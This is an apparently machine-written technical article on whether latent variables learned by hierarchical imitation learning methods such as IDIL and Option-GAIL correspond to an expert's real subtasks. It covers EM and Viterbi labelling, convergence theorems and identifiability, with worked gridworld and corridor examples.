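# Do learned latent variables in hierarchical imitation learning correspond to the expert's subtasks?

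## What a hierarchical imitation learner infers, and what it means for a label to be grounded

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from recordings of an expert, called demonstrations, rather than from a reward function or hand-written rules. Hierarchical imitation learning is a version for long tasks that can be divided into subtasks. It assumes that the expert was pursuing one subtask at each moment, and the learner tries to infer which one while learning to copy the expert's actions. The learner represents the inferred subtask as a hidden variable with a handful of possible values. It can copy the actions well even if these values match none of the expert's subtasks.

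### An agent with three places to visit

A small task in *IDIL* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2024) shows why the hidden variable is useful. An agent moves around a five-by-five square containing three landmarks (call them red, green and blue) and must visit all of them, in any order. The state, s, is what the learner can observe at one moment, here the agent's position. The action, a, is what the agent does next, here its velocity. A demonstration is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The simulated expert picks a landmark it has not yet visited, heads for it, then picks again. From the middle of the square it goes left in one demonstration and right in another, so position alone does not determine the move.

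This defeats a learner whose policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action from the state alone. The task gave 10 points for each new landmark and a small penalty per step, and the expert averaged 22.3. IQ-Learn, a strong non-hierarchical imitation algorithm, averaged 6.1 with wide variation between runs, and plain supervised copying of the actions scored −7.1. IDIL, which has the hidden variable, reached 20.6 without any subtask labels.

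The latent, x, is a hidden variable that takes one of the values 1 to K. The low-level policy, π(a|s,x), gives the probability of each action given the state and the latent. The high-level policy, ζ(x|s,x⁻), gives the probability of each latent value given the state and the previous latent value, x⁻. At each step, the agent observes the state, draws a latent value from ζ, and then draws an action from π. At the first step, a placeholder, #, stands in for the previous value. With K = 3, ideally one value would correspond to "go to the red landmark". Under that value, π would move the agent toward red from anywhere in the square, and ζ would keep the value unchanged until the agent arrived.

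The demonstrations contain the states s and actions a but not the hidden variable x. Zhang and Paschalidis (2020), in *Provable Hierarchical Imitation Learning via EM*, therefore treat the problem as statistical inference. They estimate the policies and the hidden sequence together from one unsegmented stream of states and actions. The learner assigns an integer to each step. For example, the method in *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) gives every frame of a recording an index between 1 and K, which is an arbitrary identifier with no meaning of its own.

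A latent value is grounded when something links it to a particular subtask of the demonstrator, so that a reader can interpret "x = 2" as "the expert was going to the green landmark". A good fit to the demonstrations does not establish that link. According to the survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), the training objective for one large family of methods pushes the model to explain the trajectories without fixing any particular skills in advance. Seo and Unhelkar (2025) state in *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* that without supervision they cannot associate their algorithm's latent values with the actual subtasks.

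### Options, the Agent Markov Model and occupancy

The two-level model comes from the options framework in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999). An option is a course of action that can last many steps. It has a policy, a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state, and an initiation set of states in which it may begin. The paper's example is open-the-door, which has a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, a termination condition for recognising an open door, and an initiation set of states in which a door is present. Another policy chooses the next option whenever one ends. The agent's action then depends on both the state and the option in progress, as it does for the agent among the landmarks.

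An options agent makes two high-level decisions at each step: whether to stop the current option and, if so, which to start. Jing, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Option-Aware Hierarchical Imitation Learning*, fold them into one. They assume that any option may start in any state and that stopping always leads to a different option. Write β for the probability of stopping the previous option in state s, and μ(x|s) for the probability of choosing x next. Then

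ζ(x|s,x⁻) = β·μ(x|s) + (1 − β)·1[x = x⁻],

where the last factor is 1 if x equals the previous value and 0 otherwise. Say the agent has just reached red, stops that option with probability 0.9, and is equally likely to choose green or blue. ζ then puts 0.45 on green, 0.45 on blue and 0.1 on staying with red. Jing and colleagues call the result a one-step option. *Directed-Info GAIL* (2018) had already merged the two decisions in much the same way, into a single code that depends on the state and the previous code.

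Research on modelling people uses the same structure under another name. The Agent Markov Model describes a person by a set of possible intents, a policy π that depends on the current intent, and a rule ζ for how intents change. Seo and Unhelkar (2025) call it equivalent to a hierarchical policy with one-step options. Their 2024 paper notes that an intent has no termination condition and that the model does not assume an intent lasts. These statements are compatible because the two models define the same distributions, and neither requires an intent to persist. The rule ζ can draw a new intent at every step, so expecting each intent to cover a recognisable stretch of activity is an additional assumption.

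One more definition carries much of the mathematics. The occupancy measure of a policy is how often it produces each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less:

ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ · P(state s and action a at step t).

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, the first three steps carry weights of 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081, and the weights over an endless run add up to 1. For an ordinary policy, occupancy and policy determine each other, so a learner can imitate the expert by matching the expert's occupancy. The two-level version, ρ(s,a,x,x⁻), also includes the current and previous latent values. Jing and colleagues prove that only one pair of policies produces a given ρ(s,a,x,x⁻). For instance, the probability ζ gives to a new latent value is that value's share of the occupancy of the current state and previous latent value.

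The theorem is of limited use here because applying it requires the expert's x. Demonstrations provide only ρ(s,a), and many different two-level models can produce the same ρ(s,a).

### Who needs the labels, and why they are usually missing

Sometimes the expert supplies x. *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Le, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) studies an expert who can name each subtask, such as "go to the elevator", "take the elevator down" and "walk out" for an agent leaving a building. Learning then splits into supervised problems, one for each subtask and one for choosing among them, and each value of x means what the expert said it meant. Naming subtasks also takes less effort than prescribing every movement, because the effort grows with the number of subtasks rather than the number of steps.

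Most recordings come without subtask labels. Sensors do not record intentions, and people do not announce each subtask as they work. Annotators can add labels afterwards from the video. In *Grana* (2026), marking subtask boundaries in robot recordings took about 1.1 minutes of annotator time per minute of video. At that rate, DROID, a widely used collection of 350 hours of robot demonstrations, would need about 385 hours of labelling. *FineART* (Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2026) reports no subtask-labelled hours in DROID, BridgeData V2 or Open X-Embodiment, and 1,552 of 3,553 hours in the more recent ABC-130K. The paper's own dataset has labels for all of its 1,718 hours.

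Even those labels don't come from the demonstrator. Choghari and colleagues had one group of people operate the robots and another write the descriptions, to keep the operators' biases out. This is a sensible way to get consistent text, but the text describes what a viewer thought the operator was doing. Subtask length also varies between datasets, with a median labelled stretch of 8.6 seconds in FineART and 3.5 seconds in ABC-130K. *SkillPlug* (2026) raises a related worry that skills defined by people may be too coarse or too fine for the policy's control needs.

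Someone who only wants a robot to clear a table can ignore whether its learned labels are grounded, but this matters if the robot works alongside a person. Seo and Unhelkar want to infer intents so that a machine can anticipate a person's actions well beyond the next step. If the robot mistakes "going for the red block" for "going for the blue block", it may reach for the block the person is about to pick up.

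The system in *Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) depends on the reading even more directly. It coaches two-person teams during a task by inferring each member's intent and prompting the team to pause and reconsider when the intents don't match. *Socratic* lists accurate inference of intents as a design requirement. A human annotator labels the intents in part of the training data, but having an annotator present during the task is impractical, so the system then relies on what it has learned. If it had learned without labels, value 1 might mean "the near box" in one member's model and "the far box" in the other's. A coach that compared the raw values would then interrupt two people who agreed.

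Other researchers inspect a trained policy to find out how it does the task, and for them the latent variable is itself the result they want. A claim such as "the agent has learned to approach, then grasp, then place" is about grounding, and a high success rate gives it little support.

### Three ways for the latent to miss

A *relabelling* groups the steps correctly but numbers the groups differently from what the reader expects. The steps toward red all share one value, those toward green share another, and those toward blue share a third, but red is 3 when the reader expected 1. If π and ζ both use the new numbering, the agent behaves exactly as before, so the change doesn't affect a user who only wants imitation. But a reader who assumes the expected numbering may misread every step. This is easy to fix, because three values allow only six numberings, and a few steps whose subtask is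 known can show which one the learner has used.

A *wrong partition* groups the steps differently from the expert's subtasks, so renumbering the values cannot fix it. Suppose every demonstration of the landmark task starts from the same central point, and the learner gives one value to all the steps of a clockwise tour and another to all the steps of an anticlockwise one. Once the agent is under way, its position and the direction of the tour determine where it should head. This latent can imitate better than the expert's own subtasks, because the state contains only the agent's position and not the landmarks it has visited. At the second landmark, a latent that encodes only the current target doesn't give ζ enough information to select the remaining landmark, whereas the direction of the tour does. The latent is therefore useful to someone who wants imitation, but not to someone looking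 for a subtask such as "going to red", which corresponds to neither value.

Other wrong partitions do hurt the imitation. If one value covers both green and blue, the low-level policy is again trained on opposite moves from the same spot, which is the problem that made the ordinary learner fail.

An *unused latent* takes different values without changing what the agent does. *InfoGAIL* (2017) noted that a policy given a latent code as an extra input and trained with an ordinary imitation objective "could simply ignore" the code. It added a term rewarding mutual information between the code and the behaviour, which is high when knowing one tells you a lot about the other. A milder form of the problem appeared in *Discovering hierarchies using Imitation Learning from hierarchy aware policies* (2018), where several of the options inferred from demonstrations were nearly the same. At one setting,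 a penalty on similarity lengthened the median option from about one step to six, but the error rose from 0.37 to 0.44. A user choosing by error alone would have picked options that lasted barely longer than a single action, because those had the lowest error in that experiment.

An unused latent ruins the imitator's performance in the landmark task, because the agent must choose its moves by position alone, but it may make no difference in other tasks. In Movers, a box-carrying task with human demonstrators, Seo and Unhelkar (2024) found that IQ-Learn, which has no latent, scored −65.6, while the demonstrators scored −67.6. A hierarchical learner that ignored its latent could do just as well there, so the score would not show that the latent was unused. Inspecting the latent might not show this either, because ζ can still change value at sensible-looking places on the map, and its values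 can resemble a plan even though the actions would be the same under any value.

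## How the learner fills in the missing subtask labels

A learner needs subtask labels to fit the two policies by ordinary imitation learning, but it needs the policies to infer the most likely subtask at each step. A learner that starts with neither usually alternates between labelling the demonstrations with its current model and refitting the model to those labels. This is a form of expectation-maximization (EM), a standard statistical method for models with hidden variables, in which labelling is the E-step and refitting is the M-step.

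### One training cycle

IDIL, the algorithm that solved the landmark task without labels, follows this pattern. A person chooses K, and the program sets up neural networks for π and ζ with arbitrary starting parameters. The algorithm of Seo and Unhelkar then repeats four operations:

1. For each demonstration, find the single most probable sequence of latent values under the current π and ζ.
2. Attach that sequence to the demonstration, as if the expert had supplied it.
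3. Run the current policies in the task to collect the learner's own trajectories. These come with latents, because the learner drew them itself.
4. Adjust π, and then ζ, so that the learner's trajectories resemble the newly labelled demonstrations more closely.

In Seo and Unhelkar's experiments, the program relabels the demonstrations once every 200 updates, or once per thousand steps of practice in the task. Relabeling could be this infrequent because small changes to the networks had little effect on the inferred latents.

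### Finding the most probable sequence

A demonstration of h steps has Kʰ possible latent sequences, far too many to try one by one. The Viterbi algorithm, a dynamic-programming method from 1967, keeps only the best sequence ending in each latent value. Write vₜ(x) for the probability of the best sequence that ends in x at step t, together with the expert's actions up to that step. Then

v₀(x) = ζ(x|s₀,#) · π(a₀|s₀,x)

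vₜ(x) = π(aₜ|sₜ,x) · max over x⁻ of [ζ(x|sₜ,x⁻) · vₜ₋₁(x⁻)].

At each step the program also records which previous value x⁻ gave the maximum. At the end it picks the value with the highest final score and follows the records back to the start. The number of comparisons grows as h·K², so a 100-step demonstration with four latent values needs about 1,600 instead of 4¹⁰⁰. Jing and colleagues use the same recursion in their algorithm, Option-GAIL, but write it in logarithmic form.

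Suppose a demonstration has three steps and the learner has two latent values. Red lies to the agent's left and blue to its right. The agent moves left twice to reach red, then moves right toward blue. To keep the arithmetic short, π and ζ do not depend on the agent's position. The arbitrary starting parameters give a 0.6 probability of moving left under value 1 and 0.3 under value 2. ζ gives each value a probability of 0.5 at the first step, and afterwards keeps the current value with probability 0.6.

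| Step | Action | Best score ending in 1 | Best score ending in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | left | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.300 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.150 |
| 1 | left | 0.6 × max(0.6 × 0.300, 0.4 × 0.150) = 0.108, from 1 | 0.3 × max(0.4 × 0.300, 0.6 × 0.150) = 0.036, from 1 |
| 2 | right | 0.4 × max(0.6 × 0.108, 0.4 × 0.036) = 0.0259, from 1 | 0.7 × max(0.4 × 0.108, 0.6 × 0.036) = 0.0302, from 1 |

Value 2 has the highest final score, and tracing back from it gives the sequence 1, 1, 2. This groups the steps as the expert did, with value 1 for red and value 2 for blue.

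The simplest M-step would now set the parameters from counts. Both moves labeled 1 were left, so π(left|1) becomes 1. The only move labeled 2 was right, so π(right|2) becomes 1. ζ now always starts with value 1 and leaves it half the time. Under the old parameters, the demonstrated moves had a total probability of 0.111 across all eight latent sequences, and the sequence 1, 1, 2 accounted for 27% of that. Under the new parameters, the moves have a probability of 0.25, and 1, 1, 2 accounts for all of it. The next E-step will therefore infer the same labels again. IDIL changes its parameters in small steps instead of setting them directly to the counts, but each update still makes the labels it was based on more probable.

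### How the starting point shapes the labels

Two small changes to the starting parameters each give a different result. The first is to swap the two rows of π, so that value 2 favours left. The arithmetic is the same except that the names are swapped, so the best sequence is 2, 2, 1. This is a relabelling, determined entirely by the networks' initial preferences.

The second change restores π and makes ζ keep the current value with probability 0.7 instead of 0.6. Because switching is now less probable, the sequence 1, 1, 1 scores 0.0353, higher than the 0.0265 for 1, 1, 2. Counting then gives π(left|1) = 2/3 and a ζ that never leaves value 1. The demonstrated moves now have a probability of 0.148, which is higher than at the start but well below the 0.25 that two groups achieve. Repeating the cycle can't raise it to 0.25, because ζ now gives value 2 no probability and no later E-step can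 choose it. So the starting point can influence the grouping as well as the numbering.

The same circularity is present in the quantity that IDIL tries to match. Because the demonstrations lack x and x⁻, its n-th estimate of the expert's occupancy is

ρₑⁿ(s,a,x,x⁻) = ρₑ(s,a) · p(x,x⁻ | s,a, current model).

The first factor comes from the demonstrations and the second from the learner. In the example, all three starting points share the same ρₑ(s,a), but each gives the learner a different "expert" to imitate. One expert pursues subtask 1 and then subtask 2, another reverses the order, and the third has only one subtask.

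Jing and colleagues tested Option-GAIL on a simulated walking robot, comparing the latents inferred for the expert with those the learner used in its own runs. The two sets switched in a consistent pattern, whereas they conflicted in a version trained to match only states and actions. This is good evidence that Option-GAIL learns a self-consistent model. But the method inferred the expert's latents using the learner's own policies, so a consistent mislabelling would look just as good.

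The inferred labels are not arbitrary, though. When Jing and colleagues replaced them with random ones, the robot's performance fell and the high-level policy tended to stay with one value. They also varied K, the number of available values, from 2 to 6 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and every version with at least three ended up using exactly three. The loop seems to find structure in the movements that helps a policy reproduce them, but that structure may not match the expert's subtasks.

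Chen, Lan and Aggarwal (2022), in *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, argue that Option-GAIL may collapse to one latent value, and so to a single policy for the whole task, especially when the demonstrations have no subtask labels. To discourage this, they add a term called directed information to the objective. It is high when the latent varies and an observer could predict its current value from the trajectory so far. However, many different groupings meet both conditions, and the term does not favour the expert's.

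*Online Baum-Welch algorithm for Hierarchical Imitation Learning* (Giammarino and Paschalidis, 2021) starts from random network weights and adds three penalties meant to make the options interpretable. One pushes the options toward equal use, another pushes each option to be likely in some states and unlikely in others, and the third pushes the options' low-level policies apart. These preferences are reasonable, but they come from the designer, and an expert who spends most of a task on one subtask will not fit the preference for equal use.

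Another common precaution is to train several times from different starting points. *Imitating the Imperfect* (November 2026) applies a similar alternation to a different hidden quantity, the expertise of each demonstrator. It describes random restarts as a way to reduce sensitivity to the starting point, with a stopping criterion based on the spread of the estimated expertise levels. Restarts would help with the collapsed solution in the example, since the 0.25 solution fits better than the 0.148 one. They can't help with the numbering, because 1, 1, 2 and 2, 2, 1 fit equally well.

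### Two ways to refit the policies

Option-GAIL and IDIL infer latents in the same way but differ in the M-step. Both train the learner to reduce an f-divergence between its occupancy and the labelled expert's. An f-divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are equal.

Option-GAIL does this adversarially. A second network, the discriminator D, receives a combination (s,a,x,x⁻) and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training pushes the number up for combinations from the learner's runs and down for those from the labelled demonstrations:

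min over (π,ζ), max over D: E_expert[log(1 − D)] + E_learner[log D].

Reinforcement learning then trains the policies to minimize log D. If D is 0.9 for "going left at this position while pursuing value 2", the learner does this more often than the labelled expert, and the update makes it rarer. Jing and colleagues train both levels together against the same discriminator because the levels depend on each other. In an ablation, training the high-level policy first and then freezing it performed worse.

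IDIL avoids the contest between networks by splitting the problem. Seo and Unhelkar prove that two models have the same occupancy over (s,a,x,x⁻) exactly when they agree on two smaller ones, ρ(s,a,x) and ρ(s,x,x⁻). The first determines π and the second determines ζ, so the algorithm can fit them in turn:

- To update π, treat the state and current latent together as one enlarged state. "At this position" becomes "at this position, pursuing value 1", and choosing a move from there is ordinary imitation learning. ζ stays fixed and acts as part of the environment.
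- To update ζ, treat the state and previous latent as the enlarged state, and the new latent as the action. Now π stays fixed and acts as part of the environment.

IDIL solves both with IQ-Learn, the non-hierarchical algorithm that failed on the landmark task because it had no latent. Many imitation methods find a reward function and a policy by nesting one optimisation inside another. *IQ-Learn* (2021) replaces this with a single optimisation over a soft Q-function, which scores each action in each state by its long-run reward plus a bonus for keeping behaviour random. A Q-function determines both a policy and a reward, so the learner needs no discriminator. *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (2023) also notes that the loss is convex in Q, so as a function of Q it has no local minima worse than the global minimum.

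That convexity applies to one M-step with the labels held fixed. The next E-step changes the labels, and therefore the target and the loss, so the full cycle can still converge to different solutions depending on its starting point. Seo and Unhelkar attribute IDIL's advantage over Option-GAIL in task reward largely to its more stable training, which is plausible. A more stable M-step fits the inferred labels more reliably, whether or not they are correct.

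### Keeping one sequence or weighing them all

In the worked example, the E-step treated the most likely sequence as certain, though its probability was 27% and the next most likely sequence, 1, 1, 1, had 23%. The Baum-Welch algorithm instead keeps every sequence and weights it by its probability, using one pass forward through the demonstration and one pass back. On the example, it would assign the first two steps to value 1 with probabilities of 0.69 and 0.67, and the third step to value 2 with a probability of 0.60. The M-step then uses these probabilities as fractional counts.

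Zhang and Paschalidis use this soft version, and it is still used to find options. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its option discovery on a related algorithm that Daniel and colleagues published in 2016.

Soft EM comes with a guarantee that Giammarino and Paschalidis derive for options. For any distribution q over latent sequences, and any parameters θ,

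log P(demonstrations; θ) = F(q,θ) + KL(q ‖ posterior).

Here F is a quantity the M-step can maximise, and KL is a non-negative divergence. The posterior is the probability of each latent sequence given the demonstrations and the current θ. The E-step sets q equal to the posterior, which makes KL zero, so F equals the log-likelihood. The M-step then changes θ to raise F. Since KL cannot fall below zero, the log-likelihood rises by at least as much as F. Each cycle therefore leaves the demonstrations at least as probable as before, although the process may end at a local maximum.

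Keeping only the best sequence, known as Viterbi training or hard EM, gives up this guarantee. Lember and Koloydenko (2008), in *The adjusted Viterbi training for hidden Markov models*, explain that it raises the joint likelihood of the parameters and one hidden sequence, and that its estimates are biased. Even with unlimited data, training that starts at the true parameters will generally move away from them. Allahverdyan and Galstyan (2013), in *Comparative Analysis of Viterbi Training and Maximum Likelihood Estimation for HMMs*, studied a small model whose parameters the data cannot fully determine, and found that hard training sets the undetermined ones to zero. They regard this as a useful preference for simple models, but when the goal is to recover an expert's subtasks, it could remove a transition that the expert really makes.

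These results are for hidden Markov models fitted by maximum likelihood. IDIL and Option-GAIL also use the hard E-step but combine it with occupancy matching, so they may not have exactly the same biases. They still lose the standard EM guarantee, which affects what their convergence theorems cover.

### What the convergence theorems establish

Jing and colleagues prove that Option-GAIL's loss never rises from one cycle to the next if the E-step samples latent sequences from the full posterior and the M-step reduces the loss. To save computation, their implementation uses only the single most probable sequence, so the theorem does not apply to it. They report that training still converged in their experiments.

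The paper also states that a loss of zero would make the learner's policies equal to the expert's, but this relies on its uniqueness theorem, which requires the expert's real latents. When the latents are inferred and the first condition above holds, the loss after an E-step equals the mismatch in states and actions alone, so it can reach zero even if the latent values don't correspond to the expert's subtasks.

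The corresponding result for IDIL, Theorem 2.4, concerns the approximate loss Lⁿ: the divergence between the learner's occupancy and the estimate ρₑⁿ, in which the current model has filled in the latents. Seo and Unhelkar prove that Lⁿ⁺¹ ≤ Lⁿ if

- ρₑⁿ is close to two other estimates of the expert's occupancy, and
- each update changes the policy parameters only slightly.

Small learning rates satisfy the second condition, but the first is harder to satisfy. Of the other two estimates, one keeps the inferred latents but replaces the expert's actions with those π would choose, and the other takes the labelled data one step forward using π, ζ and the dynamics of the task. Both will be close to ρₑⁿ only if the current policies already reproduce the labelled demonstrations fairly well, which freshly initialised networks do not. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about the early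 cycles, when the learner is probably settling on its numbering and groups.

As in Option-GAIL, the proof does not match the algorithm, because the proof weights the possible latents by their posterior probabilities, whereas the algorithm keeps one sequence. Even without this mismatch, the theorem would guarantee only a local optimum of the approximate loss, as Seo and Unhelkar make clear. It does not establish which subtasks the latent values stand for.

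Zhang and Paschalidis prove something much stronger about their soft algorithm: the parameters themselves approach the expert's true parameters. Write θ⁰ for the starting parameters, θⁿ for the estimate after n cycles and θ* for the truth. With high probability,

‖θⁿ − θ*‖ ≤ κⁿ · ‖θ⁰ − θ*‖ + Δ/(1 − κ).

Each cycle multiplies the existing error by κ, which must be below 1, and finite data adds an error of Δ per update. A longer demonstration makes Δ smaller. With κ = 0.5, Δ = 0.01 and an initial estimate 0.2 from the truth, the error after five cycles is at most 0.026, and no amount of further training can guarantee an error below 0.02.

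If this applied to an ordinary learner, it would largely settle the question of grounding. It depends on assumptions that are hard to meet:

- **The model is correct.** The expert must really choose actions with a two-level policy of the form the learner uses, with the same number of options. Zhang and Paschalidis also add a small, known probability that an option which should continue is replaced by one drawn at random. They acknowledge that the number of options and the form of the policy are usually unknown in practice.
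- **The start is close.** θ⁰ must lie within some radius r of θ*. Within that radius, each update must also have a unique best answer.
- **The updates contract.** κ must be below 1, which they describe as hard to verify for a practical policy. They also require the function that the M-step maximises to be strongly concave, meaning that it curves down from a single clear peak.

The theorem assumes that the learner starts near a good set of parameters, which assumes away much of the labelling problem. If renumbering the options gives an equally good set elsewhere, the theorem applies to whichever set the learner starts near. It does not show how a learner without labels would get near the set that matches the reader's numbering.

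Their numerical example is about as favourable as such a test can be. An agent moves along a line of four positions, using one option for the left end and one for the right, and the learner has to estimate only three numbers. The form of the policy already fixes much of what each option means. For instance, the stopping place for the "left end" option is set to the leftmost position, so the two names aren't freely interchangeable. The true values were 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the learner started from 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. With 8,000 steps of demonstration, the error fell by at least half in about 60% of runs. Some of the others ended at bad stationary points, where the updates stop although the parameters are wrong.

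Zhang and Paschalidis then drew random starting values below the true ones. When each parameter started up to 0.2 too low, the average error still fell by at least half. When each could start up to 0.3 too low, the algorithm failed to get close to the true values, even though the model was correct and had only three parameters to learn. IDIL starts with whole networks of arbitrary weights, and the theorem gives no reason to expect those weights to start close enough.

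## Why demonstrations alone do not fix the labels

Restarts and a stable optimiser help a learner find the model that fits best, but often many models fit equally well. If two models with different labels give every possible demonstration the same probability, no number of demonstrations can show which is right. Statisticians call a model identifiable when unlimited data would determine its parameters. In hierarchical imitation, the numbering of the latent values is never identifiable, but the grouping of the steps is identifiable under certain conditions. A corridor of five cells shows what goes wrong without them.

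### Renumbering changes no probability

Take a demonstration with states s₀ to s_h and actions a₀ to a_h. A two-level model gives it the probability

P = E · Σ over all sequences x₀…x_h of ∏ₜ ζ(xₜ|sₜ,xₜ₋₁) · π(aₜ|sₜ,xₜ),

where x₋₁ is the placeholder #. E collects the probabilities that belong to the environment, namely those of the first state and of each next state given the last state and action. None of them involves x.

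Now let σ be any renumbering of the values 1 to K, with σ(#) = #, and define a second model by

π′(a|s,σ(x)) = π(a|s,x)

ζ′(σ(x)|s,σ(x⁻)) = ζ(x|s,x⁻).

The term for each latent sequence x₀…x_h in the first model's sum equals, factor by factor, the term for σ(x₀)…σ(x_h) in the second model's sum. Renumbering maps the set of latent sequences one-to-one onto itself, so the two sums contain the same terms in a different order, and P′ = P for every demonstration.

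K values can be renumbered in K! ways, which is 6 for three values, 24 for four and 720 for six. Each numbering gives a different model with the same fit, unless two values are exact duplicates. The same renumbering must be applied to both policies, because renumbering π alone would attach the movements for "go to red" to the switching rule for "go to green", and the agent would behave differently.

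Any score that depends only on states and actions, including the likelihood and the task reward, is the same for all K! models that differ only in how their K latent values are numbered. Adding inferred latents to the training loss does not help, because renumbering the learner's latents changes the labels it infers for the expert and the labels it produces in its own runs in the same way, leaving the loss unchanged.

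### Why the one-to-one theorem does not help

For an ordinary policy, the occupancy measure gives the policy directly:

π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σ_b ρ(s,b),

where b runs over all the actions. *Model Imitation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits this result to Syed and colleagues in 2008. With the starting distribution and the dynamics fixed, no other policy has the occupancy ρ.

The formula always returns a memoryless policy, which chooses actions from the current state alone. If the expert has two levels, this policy reproduces the expert's average behaviour in each state but not how that behaviour depended on what the expert held in memory. The two-level version of the theorem needs the expert's x, and Jing and colleagues warn that matching ρ(s,a) alone causes "solution ambiguity", meaning that the learned policies can match ρ(s,a) perfectly and still differ from the expert's.

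ρ(s,a) does not contain enough information to determine a two-level model. Suppose a task has three states, one of them the fixed starting state, with two actions and two latent values. ρ(s,a) then determines three numbers, the probability of the first action in each state. The two-level model has thirteen free parameters: six in π, six in ζ, and one for the choice of the first latent value. Inferred latents cannot supply the missing information, because the learner infers them with its own model.

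### One walk along a corridor

The corridor's cells run from −2 to 2. The expert starts at 0, picks an end at random and walks there in two steps, so half the demonstrations are "right, right" and half are "left, left". Three different latents explain these demonstrations.

- **Goal.** The agent draws value 1 or 2 with equal probability and keeps it. Value 1 always moves right and value 2 always moves left.
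- **Constant.** The agent always has value 1. At cell 0 it moves left or right with equal probability, at cell 1 it moves right, and at cell −1 it moves left.
- **Step.** The agent has value 1 for the first step and value 2 for the second, and otherwise moves as the constant model does.

| Latent | Labels, walk to the right | Labels, walk to the left | Probability of each walk | Steps that agree with the goal |
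|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1/2 | 4 of 4 |
| Constant | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2 | 2 of 4 |
| Step | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 2 of 4 |

Swapping the two numbers does not raise the agreement of the constant or step latent, and random labels would agree equally well on average. The three models would still be tied after a million demonstrations.

The tie has two causes. Once the agent has left cell 0, its position identifies the goal, so the latent adds no information about its next move. At cell 0, choosing a goal at random and then making the move that goal determines produces the same data as choosing a move at random.

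A continuous range of models fits the demonstrations equally well. Suppose the agent moves right from cell 0 with probability q when the latent is 1 and with probability 1 − q when it is 2. At cells 1 and −1 the agent continues outward under either value, and the rest of the goal model is unchanged. The probability of a walk to the right is then ½q + ½(1 − q), which is ½ for every q. At q = 1 the latent is the goal, at q = ½ it has no effect on the agent, and at q = 0 it is the goal with the two values swapped. A learner could stop at any q between 0 and 1 without any loss of fit.

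### Two walks along the same corridor

The expert now makes the trip twice. Reaching an end cell immediately returns it to 0, and it then heads for the same end again. The demonstrations are "right, right, right, right" and "left, left, left, left", still in equal numbers.

When a memoryless policy returns to 0, its choice cannot depend on the first one. It therefore gives each of the two observed walks a probability of 1/4 and the remaining 1/2 to walks that go once to each end, which the expert never makes. The step latent does no better. The goal latent stores the first choice, so the goal model gives each observed walk a probability of 1/2. After ten demonstrations, its likelihood is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times that of the memoryless policy.

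The improvement comes from looking at whole walks. The memoryless policy has the same ρ(s,a) as the expert, because at each step both are equally likely to be on either side and both split evenly at cell 0. A learner that matches only state-action occupancy would accept this policy, although half its runs are wrong. Option-GAIL with only one latent value would accept it too, since a constant x adds nothing to the occupancy.

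So repetition rules out the constant latent, but one wrong model still fits the demonstrations. It is the goal latent with the two labels exchanged at cells 1 and −1 only. A double walk to the right now has the labels 1, 2, 1, 2, and one to the left has 2, 1, 2, 1. ζ changes the value at every step, and π maps value 2 at cell 1 to "right" and value 1 at cell −1 to "left". Each observed walk has probability 1/2, as before, but the labels agree with the goal on only half the steps. Value 1 now covers moving right from the centre and moving left from cell −1, and renumbering the values throughout the model does not make that a subtask.

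With two latent values, only these two groupings reach 1/2. The direction must be certain on the second visit to cell 0, so each value must correspond to one direction there. Cells 1 and −1 must have different values, or the latent would not record which way the agent had gone. This leaves two ways to assign the values at cell 0 and two ways at the outer cells. The four combinations are the goal latent and the exchanged latent, each with two possible numberings.

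A small change in the expert's behaviour would break this tie, such as sometimes pausing for a step at cell 0 before setting off. In the exchanged model, a previous value of 1 could then mean either "at 0, going right" or "just back from −1, going left". ζ receives only the current cell and the previous value, so it cannot keep the value in one case and change it in the other. The goal latent does not have this problem. A penalty on switching would also favour the goal latent, but that preference would come from the designer, not the data.

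Statistical tests can sometimes show that a hidden subgoal exists, but this does not recover its values. *Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery* (Qiu, Zheng and Zhang, 2024) proposes such tests. The simplest classifies a candidate variable as a subgoal if state and action still depend on each other once the variable is known. Renumbering the candidate's values cannot change the result. In the corridor, this test would wrongly reject the goal latent and accept the exchanged one. Given "going right", the action is the same in every cell, so it does not depend on the state. When the exchanged latent is 1, the action is right at cell 0 and left at cell −1, so it does depend on the state. The corridor is a hard case for the method because a deterministic expert violates one of its assumptions. The paper's stricter test, which also uses the next action, rejects both latents.

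### Models that the data determine up to numbering

For some families of models, researchers have proved that renumbering is the only freedom left. Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li (2023), in *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems*, study Markov switching models, which describe a series of measurements whose rule of motion changes from time to time. Write z for the measurement, such as the position of a hand, and x for the hidden value that selects the current rule. Then

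zₜ ~ Normal(mₓ(zₜ₋₁), Σₓ(zₜ₋₁)).

Each value of x has its own function m for the expected next position and its own Σ for the spread around it. The theorem has two main conditions:

- Any two values must differ in m or Σ at some position, and their distributions for the first position must differ too.
- m and Σ must be analytic, a strong form of smoothness under which a function's values on any small region determine it everywhere.

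If two models meet these conditions and give the same distribution of measurements, they have the same number of values and the same rules, though the values may be numbered differently. If x follows a Markov chain with fixed switching probabilities, the data also determine those probabilities.

The proof treats the model as a mixture of Kᵀ path distributions, one for each possible hidden sequence over T steps. Each path distribution is a product of Gaussians. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues show that no weighted sum of these distributions equals zero unless all the weights are zero, so only one set of components and weights can produce the observed distribution. Their definition also requires that if two steps share a hidden value in one model, they share one in the other, which rules out a numbering that changes over time.

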